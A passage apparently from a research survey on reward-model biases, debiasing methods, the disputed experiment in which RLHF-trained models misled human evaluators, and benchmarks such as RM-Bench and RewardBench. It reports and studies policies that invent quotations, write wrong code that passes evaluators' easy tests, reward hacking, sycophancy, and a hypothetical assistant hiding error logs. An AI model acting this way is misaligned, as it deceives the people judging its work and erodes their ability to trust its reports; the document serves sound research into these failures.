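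Suppose an original answer scores 2 points, a list adds 1 and GPT-4o's tidying adds 0.5. The rewrite with the list scores 3.5, so comparing it with the original makes the list look worth 1.5 points. The second rewrite removes the list but keeps the tidying, so it scores 2.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 1 point, which is the list's correct value.

This method comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which proves that it works under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and they must add the same amount to the score in both cases. Some of the instructions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* make the first assumption less plausible. To remove jargon, GPT-4o had to use language that a non-expert could easily understand, so the test compares a deliberately technical answer with a deliberately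 simple one. The printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, which would leave the lists in place. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but it makes the structure pairs harder to interpret.

The rewrites can also change content. In the paper's example of added length, the rewrite expands a sentence about the benefits of exercise with advice to jog or cycle for 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol.

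### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair i, let m be 1 if the model prefers the embellished answer (the one with the added feature) and 0 if it prefers the plain one. Let h be the same for the majority of the human judges. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model favours the embellished answer, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree.

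For example, suppose people choose the embellished answer in pairs 1 to 4 of ten, and a reward model scores it higher in pairs 1 to 6. The model's skew is 60%, compared with 40% for people, and its miscalibration is 20%. If the model had instead scored the embellished answer higher in pairs 5 to 10, its skew would still be 60%, but its ranking would differ from people's choice in every pair.

### Where models and people disagreed

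The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair of answers. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the answers, and three general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges.

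Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. The reward models scored the jargon-filled answer higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%, so always picking the simpler wording would have matched people far better. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

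The results for flattery show why both measures are needed. The reward models favoured the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but their preferences differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. The general models favoured it about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time, so using these models as raters would probably have made this bias worse.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. After dropping ties and fully split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this measure. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so a second panel might have disagreed with the first about as often as the reward models did.

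Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. They had the expertise the questions required, but they also knew the study's aim. The gap for jargon is more convincing because independent raters judged those pairs and agreed with each other somewhat more than chance would predict.

### From training labels to scores

To find where the biases came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the public preference collection that all four reward models were trained on. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time.

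The 65.5% and 89.5% figures come from different samples, so they don't by themselves show that training amplified the preference for structure. Answers in the training pairs also differ in content, so a better unstructured answer can win despite a real preference for structure. The rewritten pairs remove most of those differences.

Skew also doesn't measure the size of a score gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the structured answer higher in every pair that differed only in structure, giving a skew of 100%. That skew matters for best-of-n selection, but it doesn't mean the reward model fit its labels incorrectly.

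People's choices on the same rewritten pairs are a better comparison, and people chose the structured answer as often as the reward models did. Structure also had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. It is therefore poor evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences, even though it has the largest skew.

The researchers calculated the correlations for people and models on the same rewritten pairs, which avoids the problem of different samples. Each correlation measures how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers predicted which one won. The average over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but it matters more that people leaned slightly against the features while the model leaned moderately towards them.

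### Who labelled the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the preferred answers in the training data "human-chosen", but people labelled only a small part of the collection. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of the labels for each part:

| Source of the labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
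| People | 13,930 | 17% |

Even the last row overstates the human contribution. For 6,709 of those pairs, the original labels recorded whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer refused. The preferences come from a rule, added when the collection was built, that refusals win on harmful prompts and lose on harmless ones. Only 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, come from people's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

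The 65.5% figure mostly describes ArmoRM's preferences, unless the 2,500 pairs were very unlike the rest. The study shows that reward models rate jargon differently from people, but not that training on human labels caused the difference, since one reward model's biases may have carried over to the next.

The mix of topics could also have contributed. About half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are maths problems and another 14% are about coding, where technical terms are often appropriate. A reward model could learn from these pairs to associate jargon with good answers, and then favour it in answers to everyday questions. When only one answer in a pair from the training sample contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This is closer to the rate at which reward models chose jargon on the rewritten pairs (47.5%) than to the rate for people (20.9%).

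### Adding pairs in which the embellished answer loses

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new comparisons. For each feature, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer was unchanged and remained the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and added some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for the structure and jargon features.

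Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, as the changes in percentage points show.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
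| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The reward models had not favoured flattery or structure more than people did, so reducing the models' preference for these features moved them further from human judgments.

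The method can overcorrect because the feature always appears in the losing answer. In the invented dataset of 100 pairs, polish had a weight of 1.52. Adding 20 pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a polished wrong one lowers that weight to 0.50, and adding 60 lowers it to zero. With any more, the reward model starts to penalize polish. The new pairs also keep the original winner, so they repeat any error in the original label.

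Ties avoid the first problem because they pull a feature's weight towards zero but never past it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates ties by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question and labelling them equal. This teaches the reward model not to reward bullet points in irrelevant answers.

All the skew and miscalibration results measure agreement with human majorities, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. A reward model with zero miscalibration would share every mistake the raters made, including the errors that crowdworkers overlook in assertive answers. The flattery result is therefore ambiguous. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward model that favours it less often can count as worse calibrated even if a developer would prefer its choices. Only tests with verified answers can show whether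 a repair makes a reward model better at recognising correct ones.

### Editing the reward model directly

Two methods from 2026 change the reward model's internal calculations instead of its training data. Fein and colleagues subtracted a "hedging" direction from a reward model's activations and did the same for length. They compared short and long correct solutions to maths problems with wrong ones. An older reward model favoured long solutions. The makers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference but overcorrected, so these models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Subtracting the length direction reduced both biases.

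The method did not work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, all five still favoured a user's wrong suggestion at least 23% of the time, and one did so 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other losses.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward model's final layer, which converts the activations into a score. It first learns which directions in the activations correspond to features such as length and confidence. It then finds how far it can reduce each one's influence before accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs falls too much. For a new dataset, it applies the edits for the features that most affect the scores, without preference labels.

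They compared the edits with further training on rewritten pairs, similar to the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer has the more polished style, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% with the edits and to 54.5% with the extra training. They used their own rewritten pairs, so the comparison doesn't directly test the earlier repair. The selection step measures only how much a feature affects the scores, so the method could remove credit for length where longer answers are better.

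A correction that works on a fixed set of answer pairs may still fail in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an RLHF run that penalized Llama 3.2 3B for long answers. As the penalty increased, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

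The same paper surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. It recommends using the repaired reward model to select answers or train a policy, then measuring the resulting answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Liu and colleagues did part of this and found that policies trained with their edited reward model were less verbose and less sycophantic, with similar overall quality according to Claude Sonnet 5. But a general quality rating can miss a fall in factual accuracy, especially if the answers also become more confident.

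## The disputed experiment on RLHF and misled evaluators

People who rate answers can also miss a fall in accuracy, especially if training has made the wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on questions with gold labels. They reported that RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. A later review of their code found that, in one of the two tasks, the models had rarely received the text they needed to answer correctly, which changes what the result means.

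### Two tasks with gold labels

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people answered each question with no time limit, and their combined answers determined the gold label. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it.

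The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. Each problem has about 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 example arguments. For the programming task, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder 7B on reference solutions. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning and compared each model's answers from before and after that stage.

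Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the answers to the reading questions. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

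These raters were probably more careful than those behind most preference datasets. But reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so in three minutes they could search the passage for a detail but not read it all.

### Three training signals

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debates between language models. The general one learned from 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena.

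The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its APPS suite. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between the gold labels and the evaluators' verdicts.

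### Approval without correctness

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

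Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

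An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between two options, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an unsure evaluator was always wrong about a correct answer. Approval in this setting rose by only 6 points. If about half of the answers were wrong, the extra false positives alone should have raised it by about 12, so evaluators probably also rejected more of the correct answers.

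The sampling plan implies that each false positive rate is based on about 100 wrong answers. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about ±13 points. The increases are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten people. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 in both reading settings).

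Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the model after RLHF as before. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with apparent quotations containing precise economic figures, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

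The starting model also contradicted itself in ways that people noticed, for example by defending one option at first and the other by the end. The trained model argued consistently for the option it had chosen. Sometimes it quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotations because a reader who checks the passage will find them there.

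In the programming task, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the starting model's program failed the evaluator's own tests.

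The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. An evaluator quickly rejected the starting model's program because one line looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were two. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed five of the evaluator's tests.

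To find out whether the training signals were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on the gold labels and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness now rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This is good evidence that flaws in the training signals caused the effect, not reinforcement learning by itself, but it doesn't show which flaws. The reward models might have learned ordinary human weaknesses from their labels, or the experiment's setup might have introduced other flaws.

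### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found such a handicap. They had intended to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. The models seemed to be hardly using the text, so Chandna and colleagues inspected the code.

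Neither reward model was given the story when scoring the policy's arguments. The input contained only the question, the two options and the argument. The story was also missing from the task-specific model's input when it was trained on the human judgements. The general reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, so the missing story affected only its scoring.

The policy had received only the beginning of each story because the code cut the text at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, though even that is too few for many of the stories. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions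 correctly when it had the full story, so it was probably a reasonable judge of this.

These figures put a rough ceiling on accuracy. If a policy answers every answerable validation question correctly and guesses on the rest, it scores

13.6% + ½ × 86.4% ≈ 57%

GPT-4o had to say whether the text settled the question beyond doubt, so a text that fell short could still contain hints that helped a policy do slightly better. But RLHF could improve correctness very little, whatever it rewarded. The very small rise in correctness on the reading task is therefore weak evidence that RLHF favours persuasion over accuracy when both are possible.

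Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the original paper never mentions these features of the setup. An appendix table in that paper lists the inputs to each stage of training, and the passage is not among them. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and nothing in the paper describes the cut at 482 tokens. Most readers would assume that the models had the passage, because the human evaluators had it.

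### Training with the full story

In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that accepts longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also told the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The table compares the original experiment with this run and a third that again left out the stories.

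| Run | Policy's text | Reward model's text | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Opening of the story | No story | About 52% → 50% |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 | Opening of the story | No story | Stayed close to guessing |

With the full stories, reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original pattern. This shows that RLHF with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes can make a policy more accurate on this task.

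The 23-point gain probably overstates how much the policy's reading improved. The policy started at 49%, no better than guessing, even though it had the whole story. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low start mainly to limited fine-tuning, so RLHF may have supplied some basic training that the policy should already have had. Early in the run, for instance, some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, so the policy had to learn to finish within it.

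The new instructions may also have helped. They told the reward model to judge on evidence and to distrust any quotation that an automatic check against the story had not confirmed. This directly defends against invented quotations, one of the tactics in the original experiment, and ordinary reward models don't have this defence.

To separate these influences, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's text as before. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement in the corrected run. But unlike with Llama 2, accuracy didn't fall during training, even though both omissions were back. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore explain why the decline disappeared.

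This conflicts with the re-examination's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The ablation supports the more limited conclusion that missing text prevented the policy from becoming more accurate, and that the slight decline in accuracy depended on something else that a newer model or different instructions could remove. Chandna and colleagues did not test those two changes separately. Each run needed eight large GPUs for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

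The ablation also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls. Under Wen and colleagues' broader definition, the ablation still shows reward hacking, since the reward apparently rose while the policy kept guessing. The policy's arguments may have become more persuasive, or only closer to the format the reward model preferred.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. That is plausible for the corrected run. But without new human evaluations, it is unclear whether people would have accepted more wrong answers after the ablation, or whether the wrong answers that remained after the corrected run, 28% of the total, had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun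 the task-specific reward model, which had produced the largest rise in false positives.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

A longer version of the re-examination includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues, who say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They call the experiment a "model organism", a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it. They did not instruct or train the policy to deceive, and no part of the reward explicitly favoured deception. In their view, using an exploitable reward function is not the same as deliberately causing bad behaviour, because ordinary reward functions are exploitable too.

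The researchers say they left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Their results give this some support. Before RLHF, evaluators who had the story and three minutes were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so the story had not helped them much.

The comparison with real judges is limited because a person with three minutes can look up one suspicious quotation, while a reward model without the story can't. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the judges in the earlier debate research, which the original team cites as a precedent, heard the opposing argument in some conditions and had a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the text.

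The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Wen and colleagues say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. That may be true, but a developer who had to shorten texts would normally avoid questions whose answers had been cut off. Imitating hurried raters also doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy. If anything, the worrying case is a policy that could have answered correctly but learned that a persuasive wrong answer scores just as well.

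The two sides also disagree about what to call the result. Wen and colleagues distinguished their paper from earlier work by claiming to find misleading behaviour that arose unintentionally in a standard RLHF pipeline, and the term "model organism" is hard to reconcile with that claim. In their reply, they stand by the word "unintended" but describe intention as a spectrum and accept that people may draw the line elsewhere. The setup was unusual regardless of what they intended.

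### The programming result

The missing stories do not affect the programming task, where the training signal came from running the policy's programs. Chandna and colleagues found a milder problem there. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected 30–35% of them, and limited the policy's programs to the same length. A policy with little space for its program might learn to write dense code, which is harder for people to check. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain the model to find out.

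Of the human study's results, the rise in false positives from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the one the re-examination weakens least. It isn't direct evidence about preference data, however, because the training signal used no preference labels. The policy learned to pass two easy tests, and the evaluators mostly relied on easy tests of their own. The result shows that a policy trained on a weak check can produce wrong answers that people using a similar check accept.

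### What a judge without the source can reward

Even with its flaws, the reading experiment illustrates how judges who lack the information they need can reward false evidence. A reward model that sees only the question, the options and the argument must give the same argument the same score whatever the story says. Suppose it learned from its training labels that arguments with a precise quotation are right 80% of the time and arguments without one 60% of the time. The policy can then raise its expected score by 20 points by adding a quotation, whether real or invented.

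Such a judge can still mark down an argument that contradicts itself or common knowledge. But plausibility becomes a weaker sign of truth as the policy learns to argue plausibly for either option.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let G be the true value of what a system did and G_obs the value that a person expects after seeing only part of it. The person's overestimation is

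E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

In the example, a wrong answer with an invented quotation has a true value of 0 and an expected value of 0.8, so the overestimation is 0.8. RLHF based on such judgements maximises G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes people overestimate its work by more than the best policy would. Overjustification means that it sacrifices real value to make a good impression.

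Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes a log without errors as a sign of success, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. In another example, the assistant fills the log with unnecessary detail to show that it did the work. They also find that developers who know what raters can see, and how they interpret it, can sometimes correct for what raters miss. In other cases, even unlimited data from raters' judgements isn't enough to work out what people value.

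"When Your AIs Deceive You" cites the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence for deceptive inflation. The reading task fits the paper's theory only loosely, because the theory assumes that the policy can see everything and only the judge cannot. In the reading task, the policy usually couldn't identify the right answer. Its arguments misled people into believing wrong answers, but it usually had no correct answer to conceal.

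### Evidence about ordinary RLHF

The reading results are poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, or by how much. A developer training a model to answer questions about a document would normally give the document to both the policy and the reward model. In the experiment, the reward model received none of the document and the policy received a version with most of the text removed. The experiment then measured how persuasive the policy became. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. That seems right for the reading task, but nobody can say how much too large without a new human study.

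The experiment's critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, cites the original experiment as a demonstration that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. The experiment does show that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

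Some ordinary training does rely on judges who haven't seen the source. Search Arena voters can choose an answer without opening its links, and users who rate an assistant's work often see only the final result. The policy, however, has usually read the source in these cases. Neither team tested that combination, since each of their runs gave the full story to both models or to neither. A more informative experiment would give the story to the policy, withhold it from the reward model, and have people with limited time judge the answers. If the false positive rate still rose, the cause could not be that the policy lacked the information needed to answer.

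## RM-Bench and comparisons of plain correct with polished wrong answers

Wen and colleagues needed 45 people to measure how convincing their trained models had become. Testing a reward model before using it to train a policy is much cheaper. The developer takes pairs of answers with gold labels and counts how often the reward model scores the correct answer higher. How informative this count is depends on where the pairs come from.

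A random sample of the preference data, set aside before training, is the easiest source of test pairs. As with the invented dataset, this sample has the same kinds of rater mistakes as the training data and is missing the same comparisons, so any shortcut that works in training also works on the test.

*RM-R1* (2025) describes an extreme case in the Skywork preference collection. In one part, about 30% of the total, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that no chosen answer had. A scorer that checked only for this marker would get all of those pairs right and, by guessing randomly on the rest, would reach about 65% accuracy on a random held-out sample.

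An independent test set needs new prompts, and someone has to verify which answers are correct without relying on preference labels. Style also has to vary separately from correctness, so that the test includes comparisons of plain correct answers with polished wrong ones.

### Nine comparisons for every prompt

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test with verified answers and controlled style, though its prompts come from existing public benchmarks. Earlier tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but in RM-Bench GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both correct and wrong. The exceptions are harmful replies to dangerous requests, which came from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B.

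For the chat section, GPT-4o answered 519 factual prompts. The researchers then gave it 23 examples of how to insert an error into a correct text and had it do the same to its own answers. Human annotators checked that each original was correct and that each altered version contained a real error. If either check failed, the researchers dropped the prompt, which left 183. (One table in the paper lists 129, but only 183 fits the percentages it reports.)

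For maths and coding problems, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used reference answers or unit tests to find a correct one and a wrong one. This left 529 maths and 228 coding problems. GPT-4o made these errors without being told to, so they are probably closer to the mistakes a policy makes in training. The last section has 441 safety prompts, where the correct response is to refuse a dangerous request or answer a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

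The researchers had GPT-4o write detailed answers with Markdown formatting, remove the formatting for a plain-text version, then summarise that for a short one. The correct chat answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong answers, which gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
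| **Correct: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are the averages over the cells with those labels, and random guessing gives 50% on each. A reward model that gives polish more weight than correctness, like the one fitted to the hundred invented pairs, would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

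The overall average can hide this kind of bias. A scorer that follows style alone gets every easy comparison right, every hard one wrong and half of the normal ones right, so its average is 50%, the same as random guessing.

RM-Bench doesn't perfectly separate style from correctness. The wrong detailed answers in the chat section are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a preference for length slightly lowers even normal accuracy. The paper also doesn't say whether annotators checked the rewritten versions, and summarizing a wrong answer could have removed its error.

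### Schrödinger's cat

One of the prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. Liu, Yao and colleagues used it to test the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct answer, saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false answer's score to 4.66.

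Best-of-n selection would return the longest of these three answers. Judged by accuracy alone, the comparison between the first two would look like a success, since the correct answer scored 0.01 higher.

### The 2024 results

RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leading reward models of 2024, had the best average accuracy, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Style therefore lowered its accuracy on hard comparisons to below the 50% expected from chance.

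The 46.6% figure understates the problem for ordinary questions. The same reward model's hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in coding. The overall figure weights the four sections equally, so the model's hard accuracy in safety must have been about 93%. Refusing a dangerous request and complying with it are so different that style has little influence. Averaged across the other three sections, picking the lower-scored answer would have been right more than twice as often as picking the higher-scored one.

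A reward model can also score well on hard comparisons because it is biased towards plain answers. SteerLM-70B scored 68.9% on hard chat comparisons, about twice the Skywork model's score, but only 41.4% on easy ones. Developers therefore need to look at both figures.

### Progress and its limits

The best hard accuracy is now far higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.5% for an experimental model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 97.6% on easy comparisons. The 93.5% was still the highest hard accuracy in a comparison that *Patterning in Practice* reprinted in September 2026.

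The Skywork team kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and changed the data. They collected 40 million pairs from public sources and selected 26 million. Human raters labelled some of the pairs, and their judgements guided language models that labelled the rest. The raters had to check facts with a search engine and check code by having it run.

A smaller experiment by the same team measured how much these tools helped. The team started with a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had checked under different conditions. The score rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 under the full protocol with search and other tools. Each condition used a different sample of pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, but the gain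 from the full protocol is larger than that. Raters evidently provide more useful labels when they can check the answers instead of only reading them.

The weakness persists in other reward models. Qwen3-8B trained on the same 26 million pairs reached a hard accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 86.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the smallest Qwen3 model reached only 54.8%. Training on older data also still causes the weakness. *Patterning in Practice* trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the earlier Skywork collection, and the model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones.

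The 93.5% result comes from the model's own developers. RM-Bench's prompts are public, and the main text of the Skywork paper reports no check for overlap between them and the 40 million pairs. The result shows that a reward model can do well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, but not that it would do equally well with new prompts or other kinds of polish.

Progress is also hard to judge from some newer papers. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to list the differences between two answers and decide which ones matter before it picks a winner. They say it surpasses all open-source reward models, with 76.1% overall on RM-Bench. But their main table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model scored 96.0%. The table also doesn't report hard accuracy separately, so readers can't see how much style still affects the results.

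### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. Many prompts and answers came from existing benchmarks. By 2025 several reward models scored above 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. A reward model usually has to pick the correct answer from four instead of two.

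The new benchmark also has a factuality section with 475 prompts. Some of its wrong answers came from ordinary sampling, and others from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. One answer about cricket, for example, includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Two language models independently judged each answer's accuracy. The researchers kept a label only when both agreed, and checked some examples themselves. These labels are weaker than RM-Bench's for chat, because two language models can make the same mistake. The section also doesn't control for style, so it can't show whether a reward model would choose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one.

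Another section, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among correct ones. Suppose the correct answers score between 2.0 and 3.0 and the best wrong answer scores 1.5. The order is right, but a policy could gain more by switching from one correct answer to another (up to 1.0) than by replacing the wrong answer with a correct one (as little as 0.5). Some researchers leave this section out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, used only the other 1,763 prompts because the Ties prompts did not suit its evaluation method.

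The table gives percentage scores for six reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Factuality in RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
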